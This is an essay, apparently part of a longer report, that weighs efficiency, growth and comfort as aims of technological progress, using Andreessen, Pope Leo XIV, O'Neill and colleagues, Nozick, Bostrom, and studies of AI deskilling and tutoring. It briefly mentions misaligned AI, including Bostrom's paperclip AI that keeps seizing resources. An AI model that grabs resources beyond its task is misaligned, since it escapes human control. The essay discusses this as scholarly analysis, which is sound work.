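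The planners could instead ask how much each household would want to be paid to put up with the noise. The richer households might ask for $5,000 each and the poorer ones for $3,000, since having little money doesn't limit what people can ask for. The total would then be $5 million for the richer district and $15 million for the poorer one, so the efficient route would run over the richer district. Which route is efficient therefore depends on whether residents already have a right to quiet or have to buy it, and efficiency can't settle that.

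Defenders of the Kaldor–Hicks test reply that governments make thousands of such decisions, so somebody who loses from one will probably gain from others. They add that it is cheaper to help the poor through taxes than to design every decision to favour them. This is a good argument if the losses fall on different people each time or the poor actually receive that help, but it is much weaker if the same people keep losing.

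### Andreessen's argument for growth

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known defence of the view that faster technological progress makes everyone better off. Andreessen argues that growth is progress because it leads to more life, knowledge and wellbeing, while societies that stop growing end up fighting over what they have. He claims that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that long-run growth has to come from technology.

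Technology raises productivity, which Andreessen argues lowers prices, raises wages and creates new kinds of work. He thinks free markets do this best because prices carry information that no central planner has, and sellers who serve customers badly go out of business. Technology and markets therefore reinforce each other in what he calls, after Land, the "techno-capital machine". He concludes that people should deliberately speed it up.

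The step about markets does not account for people outside the trade, who may lose from it. Andreessen writes that when a buyer meets a seller, "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen", which is roughly true of those two sides. The warehouse owner and the company that sold the robots both gained from their deal, but the three workers had no part in it.

Andreessen's best evidence that the gains spread comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices, and Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. Nordhaus studied American business from 1948 to 2001, and his estimate is strong evidence against the idea that inventors keep most of the gains. But he added up dollars much as Kaldor and Hicks did, so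 his estimate doesn't show how the other 98 per cent is divided between rich and poor. It is also an average over a period in which competitors usually caught up with an inventor. If a few AI companies stayed ahead of everyone else, they might keep a much larger share.

Andreessen overstates his case when he writes that everything good is "downstream of growth". People enjoyed music and friendship for thousands of years during which economies barely grew. He also wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. At a thousand times the American rate of about 9 kilowatts per person, eight billion people would use about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is well past Type I on the Kardashev scale and more than half the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If it came from the fission and fusion plants he recommends, nearly all of it would end up as extra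 heat, and the planet would have to become some 30°C hotter to radiate it away. Most of this growth would therefore have to happen off Earth.

Andreessen treats efficiency as a means to other ends, and the word doesn't appear in his manifesto. He writes that the ultimate mission of technology is to advance life on Earth and in the stars, and that material abundance matters because it gives people more freedom to choose how to live. Making more with less serves both goals. Verdon doesn't value efficiency for its own sake either. If he did, he would want people to achieve the same things with less energy, but he measures progress by how much energy civilisation captures.

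A fairer criticism is that accelerationists leave the direction of technology to markets, which reward firms for efficiently providing whatever customers will pay for. That efficiency can become the goal of technological development even though nobody has called it good in itself.

### What higher productivity has done for people

Around 1800, roughly three quarters of American workers farmed. Today fewer than one in fifty do. Farmers who grow more food per hour free other people to become nurses and engineers. Over the same period, the share of the world's children who die before they are five fell from about 40 per cent to about 4 per cent. An English worker in 1800 worked about six hours to earn an hour of reading light from a tallow candle. By the 1990s, a worker could earn an hour of electric light in less than a second. Factory workers in industrial countries worked around 3,000 hours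 a year in 1870, and their descendants work roughly half as many.

Rising incomes explain only part of this. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that they accounted for 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in world life expectancy from the 1930s to the 1960s. He attributed much of the rest to medical and public-health methods, such as vaccines and mosquito control, which poor countries could adopt too. His estimate is stronger evidence for the benefits of technology than for those of economic growth.

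Efficiency also appeals because it lets people disagree about ends. If nurses can do their paperwork in half the time, the hospital can treat more patients, or the nurses can spend longer with the ones they have, or go home early. People who disagree about which of these is best can all welcome the time saved. An accelerationist can fairly add that waiting for everyone to agree on the purpose of life would have prevented improvements as basic as a better plough. But the argument assumes that whoever controls the saving will use it for something worthwhile, and the hospital's owners may instead employ fewer nurses.

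### Income and life satisfaction

If higher productivity makes life better, richer people should be more satisfied with their lives. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier on average than poorer ones at any one time, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier between 1946 and 1970, even though they had become much richer. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours. A pay rise pleases a worker partly because it moves her ahead of other people, which doesn't happen when everybody gets one.

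In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied, and satisfaction tends to rise as economies grow. Each doubling of income went with about the same gain in satisfaction, and they saw no income level at which the gains stopped. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that income and happiness move together through recessions and recoveries, but not over the long run. In China, South Korea and Chile, incomes had doubled within twenty years with no clear rise in satisfaction.

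The dispute continues, because comparisons between countries mostly support Stevenson and Wolfers but the history of the United States supports Easterlin. American income per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but the share of Americans who call themselves very happy is no higher. In the World Happiness Report of 2025, the United States came 24th, well behind Costa Rica, where income per person is about a third as high after adjusting for prices.

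Psychologists have had a similar argument about day-to-day mood. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' mood stopped improving at an income of about $75,000, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask more than 30,000 working Americans how they felt at random moments, and in 2021 he reported no such ceiling. He and Kahneman then went through the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and agreed in 2023 that mood keeps improving with income for most people but levels off at about $100,000 for roughly the unhappiest fifth.

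Happiness may also help people earn more, so these surveys can't prove that money causes happiness. Better evidence comes from Swedish lottery players. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But a prize also makes winners richer relative to their neighbours, so the study doesn't show what happens when everyone's income rises at once.

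Data on income and wellbeing support the claim that an extra dollar matters much less to someone who already has plenty. If each doubling of income brings the same gain in wellbeing, going from $2,000 to $4,000 a year is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, so on average each extra dollar does 25 times as much for the poorer person. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that extra income doesn't significantly improve people's wellbeing once they have met their needs, which is too strong as a claim about individuals.

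The warehouse robots look worse on this scale. Suppose the owner already made $1 million a year, and each of the three workers made $40,000 before losing half of it. The owner's income rises by about a seventh of a doubling, while each worker's falls by a whole one. The workers' combined loss is then about 22 times the owner's gain, even though the robots pass the Kaldor–Hicks test with $40,000 to spare. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that differences between people predict what happens when one person's income changes. But the gap is so wide that the workers' loss would still exceed the owner's gain even if the estimate were off by a lot.

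### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is always measured against a particular output. A school that gets the same exam results from a shorter day looks more efficient, but it may have shortened the day by dropping music. Some activities have no output apart from the activity itself. A man who spends an hour with his grandmother could exchange the same news in ten minutes, but that wouldn't make the visit more efficient, because its purpose is to spend time together.

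The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought modern societies had largely stopped asking what things were for. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used "technique" to mean any method that people had worked out rationally and adopted because it was the most efficient, whether in a factory, an office or a propaganda ministry. He argued that once people can calculate which of two methods works better, they no longer really choose between them, just as no one chooses whether four is greater than three. He also thought that new methods create problems only further methods can solve, so technique grows almost by itself and people come to judge it by efficiency alone.

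This resembles Land's picture of capitalism as a loop that grows in order to grow, but Ellul was appalled by it. He denied being a fatalist and hoped that people who recognised the pressure might resist it.

Governments have sometimes rejected a more efficient technology. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. (President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in 2025.) Supersonic planes could cross the country faster, but the government gave priority to people's sleep. Which technology is more efficient depends on what people decide to measure. Ellul's view that people can't refuse the more efficient method is closer to the truth for competitors who can't set the rules. A factory owner who refuses on principle to automate may go bankrupt, whereas a government can make a rule that binds every factory.

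### The Pope on efficiency

Leo XIV (2026) applied this worry to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May. It was his first encyclical, a formal letter from a pope to the Church. He writes that technological development has greatly improved living conditions, and even calls technological progress "valuable in itself". The Acton Institute, which defends free markets on religious grounds, stresses that the letter is not Luddite. He objects to what he calls, following Pope Francis, the technocratic paradigm, in which efficiency, control and profit alone shape people's decisions. The Mercatus Center, a market-friendly research institute, likewise thinks he is mainly concerned that these forces will push vulnerable people aside.

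In paragraph 104 Leo XIV argues that AI can't be morally neutral because every tool embodies choices about "what it measures, ignores and optimizes". For example, a program that ranks job applicants by how long people like them stayed in earlier jobs will mark down those who left work to care for a sick parent, even if the employer means no harm. Someone therefore has to examine how the designers built the program as well as whether people use it for good purposes. Leo XIV rejects systems that treat some lives as less worthy or exclude people without any chance of appeal.

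In paragraph 106, Leo XIV writes that asking for slower adoption of AI is at times a way of caring for people, not opposition to progress, because laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. Otherwise, he warns, people will hear that change is "necessary and inevitable" while whoever controls the data and computing power shapes the rules. Verdon calls progress inevitable, but the Pope mentions neither him nor e/acc. *‘The Grand Humbling’*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter by one of the Pope's supporters, interprets one section as a reply to accelerationist rhetoric. The movements the Pope names are transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings, and posthumanism, whose radical adherents expect humanity to enter a new evolutionary stage.

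Leo XIV argues against efficiency as a final standard in paragraphs 112 to 114. If efficiency becomes the ultimate measure of value, he writes, people are tempted to see themselves as "a project to be optimized". He thinks it is always a mistake to make one part of life absolute, intelligence included, and compares the result to an ecosystem that a single species has overrun. Parasites and their hosts can also live in stable balance, so the comparison illustrates his point without proving it, for the same reason that evolution can't prove e/acc's.

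He would judge a civilisation by the care it offers rather than by "the power of its means", and his examples include reading to a child and keeping an old person company. This is nearly the opposite of the Kardashev scale. But care often needs powerful means. Parents in 1800 presumably loved their children as much as parents do now, but four in ten of those children died in childhood.

Leo XIV warns in paragraph 117 that if people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will find it easier to regard some lives as less worthy, and then to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest. The first step doesn't always lead to the next. An optician who improves a boy's eyesight doesn't think less of him for having needed glasses. But in the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them in institutions, in the name of improving the population.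 The warning is best read as describing a danger, not as proving that enhancement is wrong.

Parts of the letter require Christian belief. Leo XIV bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, and says that illness, old age and other limits can open people to God. He also holds that people can become more than human only through grace. An unbeliever has no reason to accept these claims, though equal dignity has other defences, such as Kant's appeal to people's capacity to reason about how to act. The criticism of efficiency does not depend on these religious claims, because anyone can see that designers choose what a system measures, and an atheist can think that love and friendship matter as much as output.

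### Replies to the Pope

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, isn't religious, but says his disagreements with the letter have little to do with God. He favours economic growth but isn't an accelerationist, because he fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He accepts that it is a mistake to make one aspect of life absolute, but replies that this is no reason to stop being efficient. That is true, and Leo XIV doesn't say otherwise, since he objects to efficiency as the *ultimate* measure. Still, the letter gives little help in deciding how much efficiency to give up. For example, knowing that care matters more than output doesn't help a hospital manager decide whether to spend the next million on a scanner or on more nurses.

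Mowshowitz also complains that the Pope's reasons for caution would apply just as well to a telephone or a law book. He points out that rigid procedures can protect the weak better than human judgement. He says that when American universities dropped the SAT, a standard admissions test, in the name of equality, poorer students lost places because they did better under the test than when admissions officers weighed up the whole person. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human decisions are kinder. It doesn't answer paragraph 104, though, because somebody also had to choose what the SAT measures.

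Blake Scholl, whose company Boom is developing a supersonic airliner, called the letter a "bad take". He argued that technological revolutions destroy some jobs and create others, and that if people had clung to their jobs, they would still be ploughing by hand (Techflie, 2026). The history of farming supports him so far, but whether AI will do the same depends on what happens to wages. The Pope, however, welcomes the automation of menial tasks and doesn't ask anyone to preserve every job. He does want companies to put creating and keeping jobs ahead of profit. Mowshowitz thinks that forcing them to do so would wreck economies, and would much rather let the changes happen and redistribute the gains. In Kaldor and Hicks's terms, he wants to install the robots and pay the compensation. That is probably the better policy if the payment comes. The Pope has reason to worry that it won't, and he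 also thinks that people need work for more than the wage.

David Sacks agreed with the Pope that AI should be a tool that helps people, but asked how anyone would stop governments from using new powers over AI to censor and spy on citizens. The newsletter Letters from Leo notes that his objection suits the firms he invests in. The objection is still serious, but it concerns who should control AI, and a person could share it while agreeing with what the Pope wrote about efficiency. The same is true of Barton Swaim's objection to regulation. The Week's *AI* quotes Swaim, of the Wall Street Journal, as saying that "nobody yet understands the moral import of AI" and that calls to regulate it are dangerous, but this lack of understanding is at least as good a reason to proceed carefully.

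Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was disappointed for a different reason. He wanted the Pope to say what remains distinctive about people once machines think better than they do. The Pope gives a partial answer in paragraphs 113 and 114, where he writes that intelligence isn't what makes a life valuable. Even Pirate Wires (2026), a publication friendly to the technology industry, called his warning about a few people steering AI for everybody "not stupid".

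### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues, a group of economists and environmental scientists, reach similar conclusions from economics. They argue that the economy has the wrong objective, endless growth in GDP (the market value of everything a country produces), and that AI developed in such an economy will probably be misaligned too. They quote no accelerationist who makes efficiency a final good, but they object to what they call effective accelerationism's "blind faith in markets" because markets distribute things according to ability to pay and advertising shapes what people want. They also complain that accelerationists would manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century system, but an institution's age proves little, since the democracy that O'Neill and colleagues hope to deepen is even older.

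The weakest step in O'Neill and colleagues' argument is from the economy's goal to the AI's goal. They write that developers in a growth economy would be "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Developers train models to predict text, complete tasks and earn good ratings, none of which amounts to maximising GDP. A model could also be badly misaligned in an economy that didn't grow. Their argument works better as a claim about incentives. Companies competing for profit have reason to release products early and spend less on safety, whatever goal the product ends up with.

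They recommend replacing maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough at once without pushing any one quantity to the extreme. They draw on the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks the minimum that people need in areas such as health and education, and whose outer ring marks limits on environmental damage. A surplus in one area can't make up for a shortage in another, so a rise in total income wouldn't excuse the loss of the warehouse workers' livelihoods, although Kaldor and Hicks's test allows that exchange.

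An AI told to bring humanity inside the Doughnut may be less dangerous than one told to maximise GDP, as O'Neill and colleagues think, but a target of "enough" doesn't remove the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who invented the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, pointed out that an AI asked for only a fixed number of paperclips could still keep seizing resources to check its count.

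O'Neill and colleagues also compared 417 occupations by their exposure to automation and by how satisfying and meaningful workers find them. In estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be the least satisfying. That pattern had weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023, which account for language models, and teachers and therapists were now among the exposed. Exposure doesn't mean that AI will replace these workers, but the older case for efficiency relied on machines taking over work that most people were glad to escape. They propose that governments consider who enjoys a task when deciding whether to automate it.

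Their policies include caps on energy use by data centres, non-profit ownership of the leading AI companies and a guarantee of socially useful jobs. But it is hard to know when a society has enough. Citizens deciding in 1900 what counted as enough couldn't have included antibiotics, because nobody had discovered them. O'Neill and colleagues could answer that they want to cap resource use, not the growth of knowledge, and they do favour AI that helps scientists make discoveries. However, research also takes energy and computing power, so whoever sets the cap will have to guess which discoveries it might prevent.

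## Comfort as the aim of progress

Comfort here means freedom from pain, effort and inconvenience. Well-being is broader and means how well a life goes for the person living it. A prisoner with a soft bed and good meals may be comfortable and still have a bad life. A woman who spends a wet week camping with her children may be cold and tired but glad she went. Much of technology, from anaesthetics to dishwashers, makes people more comfortable, and few of them would give it up, but this doesn't show that comfort is the ultimate aim of progress.

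Almost nobody in the dispute over e/acc thinks comfort should be the aim of progress. Pope Leo XIV sees value in some human limits. On the accelerationist side, Andreessen's manifesto attacks the Last Man, a figure from Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). Nietzsche's last men have given up everything difficult, take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and boast that they have invented happiness.

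Technology may drift towards comfort anyway, because customers pay for it. Andreessen despises the Last Man, but the markets he relies on serve the Last Man as readily as anyone else. He could reply that people also buy things that demand effort, such as climbing ropes and violins. Whether markets produce too much comfort therefore depends on what people want and whether it is good for them.

### The experience machine

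In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

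The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces Nozick's 1989 version of the thought experiment, which closes several loopholes. The choice is for life. Users forget that they have plugged in, so the knowledge can't spoil their pleasure. Friendly aliens offer the machines to everybody, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others.

If hedonism is true, anyone with an ordinary life would be better off in Nozick's experience machine. Yet most people say they wouldn't plug in. Nozick thought this was because people care about more than how their lives feel. They want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and a body floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. If he was right, comfort can't be the highest good either, since the machine supplies all the comfort anyone could want and much joy too.

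### What the experiments found

For decades, many philosophers thought this argument had refuted hedonism. But people also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 1994 the legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested testing for this bias by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. If they refuse to plug in because they value reality, most of them should want to leave.

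Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a simulation, and to choose between staying in the machine and returning to reality. Each of his three main versions went to 24 students. In one, the student was really an inmate in a maximum security prison, and in another a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The third gave no details about the student's real life. Only 3 of the 24 students in the prison group chose reality, while about half of each other group chose to stay in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent chose reality when the question was reversed, but doesn't mention that this figure comes from the prison version. The omission makes people sound far keener on the machine than they were.

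De Brigard concluded that status quo bias explains people's reluctance to plug into an experience machine, so their reluctance is no evidence that they value reality. His figures support a weaker conclusion. About half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to leave the machine, even though they had no reason to expect more pleasure outside and status quo bias would have encouraged them to stay. Some may only have been curious, but reality probably mattered to others. With only 24 students in a group, the exact shares are unreliable.

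For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed first-year students in New Zealand. Given Nozick's own scenario, 66 of 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality, but about a third of them gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Weijers then asked other students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most there. This time 55 per cent chose the machine.

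Status quo bias accounts for only part of this difference of about 40 percentage points. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 12 points to it, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing distractions such as the fear of a breakdown. In a newer survey he reports, 42 per cent of 140 American adults thought accepting a place in the machine would be best for them. When he told a separate group of 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, the share was 68 per cent. Weijers infers that much of what people value in reality is the people they know. He may be right, but a hedonist would also expect this result, because staying out would have meant a miserable life without any of them.

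Two other studies changed the choice. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves them in the real world. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill, so many people seem to object less to artificial pleasure than to being cut off from the world. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, one real and one in a machine. More than 90 per cent chose the real one. However, they could not answer that the lives were equally good, and even someone fairly sure of hedonism might pick the real life in case hedonism is wrong, since the stranger would lose no pleasure.

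Nozick's machine therefore no longer refutes hedonism by itself. But this doesn't support comfort as the aim, because none of these studies offered people comfort alone. Nozick let users program uncertainty into their experiences, and users of the machine Weijers described in 2018 still struggled towards goals and felt grief. Hedonists can also reject comfort as the highest good because some of the greatest pleasures come from doing difficult things, and a life without any difficulty might be very boring.

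### *Brave New World* and the wood stove

Aldous Huxley imagined a society devoted to comfort in his 1932 novel *Brave New World*. Its government conditions people from before birth to like the work it has planned for them, and gives them a drug called soma whenever they feel low. One of its rulers, Mustapha Mond, explains to John, an outsider who has read Shakespeare, what the state has given up for comfort. It has got rid of tragedy, which needs people who can't have what they want. It suppresses scientific discoveries that might upset anyone. It also suppresses labour-saving inventions, because people grew restless and took more soma when it gave Ireland a four-hour working day. John rejects comfort and says he wants God, poetry, real danger and freedom.

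Putting comfort first means giving up anything that conflicts with it, and Huxley's *Brave New World* shows what might be lost. Accelerationists have good reason to agree with John, since Mond suppresses the kind of research they want. But a novelist can make the conflict sharper than it is in real life. People in rich countries have painkillers and central heating, and they still go to see *King Lear*. Much of the book's horror also comes from tyranny, which would be just as bad without the comfort. In 1946 Huxley regretted having given John only two options, the World State or a harsh life on a reservation.

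The philosopher Albert Borgmann described a loss that can occur without a tyrant imposing it. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compared a wood stove with central heating. The stove gave the family a place to gather, and someone had to cut the wood, carry it in and know how to light the fire. Central heating provides the same warmth without the gathering place or the work, using machinery that most people never see or understand.

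Borgmann called such a thing a device, and what it provides a commodity. Engineers improve a device by making the commodity safer, easier to get, and available instantly and everywhere, so people need less skill and attention to enjoy it. A family that installs central heating chooses only an easier way to keep warm. But it also loses the shared work and the gathering place, and measuring the room's temperature would not reveal that loss.

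Borgmann's argument depends on whether the lost activity is worth having, and for many people it isn't. About two billion people still cook on open fires or simple stoves, and the World Health Organization estimates that the smoke kills roughly three million people a year. Borgmann wanted people to protect a few demanding activities, such as cooking a proper meal, playing music or running long distances, without giving up their central heating. He called these activities focal practices. Anyone can take one up, but an easier option is available every evening, and Americans spend more than half their leisure time watching television.

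### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. They would lose their jobs, and they would also have less reason to exercise, learn languages or bring up their children, which is how they imagine spending their free time, because they do much of this for its results. A pill could keep them fit without the gym, a machine could write Spanish into their brains without lessons, and a robot might even be better than a father at settling a baby. Bostrom uses the term "deep redundancy" for this condition, in which human effort is no longer needed for anything, in leisure or at work.

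He thinks much would remain. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and have richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial purposes, as players do in games. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. People would also still have ties to one another and to their traditions. For example, a woman who wants her brother to sing at her wedding wouldn't accept a machine in his place just because it had a better voice.

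Chess supports part of this answer. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and the game has since become more popular than ever. But chess players are still needed in other parts of their lives, and nobody knows whether people could be satisfied if every purpose were like chess. Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose might become scarcer, though he thinks such a life could still be much better overall than life today. Everyone in his solved world is already as comfortable as they could wish, so his question of how they could live well makes sense only if comfort isn't the highest good.

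### What AI does to people's skills

People can hand difficult tasks to machines long before they live in a solved world, and they may lose skills by doing so. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

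That is about a fifth fewer, but the researchers didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so some other change at the clinics may explain the difference. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the result a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

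| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The figures for the less experienced doctors are less reliable because three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

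Patients may benefit from AI even if their doctors become less skilled. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The danger is that the system will sometimes be unavailable or wrong. Sánchez also reports that people read mammograms much less accurately when AI gave them incorrect suggestions.

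Students face a different risk, because they may never acquire a skill at all. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions and then took a test without help. Those with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on the test. Bastani and colleagues think these pupils used the chatbot as a crutch. Pupils with a version that gave hints but not answers solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI.

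Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had conflicting results. Researchers usually give such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) found a gain of that size in Sierra Leone. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used Gemini for half their maths lessons over eight weeks, with students working in pairs on lessons their teachers had designed. Students who started stronger gained more. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1 per cent of its messages, so the trial didn't test what happens when AI does the work for students.

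*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils in remedial maths classes at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils who used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the website without AI. The typical pupil messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which she had made a mistake, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of heavy use.

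*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at an American university in which students did worse with an AI tutor built into their courses. But in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built their own AI tools for 55 classes with 7,200 students, and scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues credit the instructors, who knew their students and mostly required them to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. That explanation would fit the Turkish results, but the trial was too small to show which of the many designs worked.

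Unrestricted AI does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. These students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and the gain remained a week later, though the essays they wrote without AI hardly improved. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that students with free access to a tutor learned more than those who had to read by themselves first.

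Some effort teaches a skill, while other effort only slows learning. A student who asks AI to explain a confusing paragraph may learn faster, but one who asks it to solve an equation skips practice she needs. The evidence mostly fits this distinction and gives little support to the idea that ease in general makes people less capable, although teachers can't always tell in advance which effort teaches a skill.

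### In defence of comfort

Many people have too little comfort, so worrying about too much can seem like a luxury. The Lancet Commission on palliative care found in 2017 that low-income countries received only 0.1 of the 299 tonnes of morphine and similar painkillers distributed worldwide each year. A warning about the Last Man is of no use to someone dying in pain in one of those countries. This is a strong argument for relieving pain first, and it shows that relief is worth having for its own sake. But other things may be too, and people whose pain has been relieved still have to decide what to do with their lives.

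Defenders of comfort can also argue that hardship has no value in itself. Mark Seery and colleagues, who followed about 2,400 Americans for several years, reported in 2010 that people who had been through some adversity had better mental health than those who had been through a lot or none. But even if adversity caused the difference, it would be valuable only for the resilience it produced, and a less painful way of building the same resilience would be better.

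Effort is a harder case, because it is sometimes part of what people want. A man who takes a helicopter to the top of a mountain gets the same view as a climber, but he hasn't climbed the mountain. Critics of comfort have a much stronger argument when they defend this kind of effort than when they defend suffering.

The best defence of comfort is that people can still choose effort for themselves. Dishwashers don't stop anybody from washing up by hand, and people who no longer have to carry water can run marathons. A government that made life harder for everyone's good would be insulting as well as cruel. This argument works well for adults who know what they are giving up, but less well for the Turkish pupils, who chose the easier way to practise, learned less, and needed someone to design a better tool for them. Choosing effort later in life also depends on what people learned when they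 were young. An adult who never learned to read music can still take up the piano, but will find it much harder than someone who had lessons as a child.

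## What speed is worth when it may bring catastrophe

Slower progress makes people wait longer for whatever they want from it, and some die waiting. Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its vaccination campaign, and ten years later the disease was gone. If the WHO had stepped up the campaign a year earlier and it had gone just as well, it would have saved roughly two million more lives.

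Accelerationists make the same point about AI. Andreessen's manifesto calls it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented even a tenth of these deaths, about six million more people would die for each year of delay.

The argument assumes that going faster wouldn't cause more deaths than it prevented. Drug regulators face this trade-off all the time. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new medicines for the US government, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker sent better safety data. The drug was later found to cause severe birth defects, and her delay probably spared thousands of American children. If the drug had been safe and life-saving, her delay would have led to deaths, but hardly anyone would call it murder.

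### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made about the largest possible estimate of the loss from delay by counting the people who never get to live because civilisation has not yet spread to other stars. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars. If a civilisation surrounded each star with computers that performed 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ people at once. A century's delay would then prevent about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion ordinary humans around each star and still got more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

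Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, even though all this seems to favour the greatest possible speed. He complains, much as Verdon might, that "unused energy is being flushed down black holes", but he reasons that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of its value, as would one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A ten-year delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

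The founders of e/acc want a larger civilisation and the spread of consciousness beyond the solar system, so by this arithmetic they should be very cautious. Their best reply is that a slowdown might never end. If a world government stopped technology permanently, most of the future's potential would be lost, as it would be through extinction. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent would therefore do more harm than good. This is a reason to oppose permanent controls, but not a delay that would almost certainly end.

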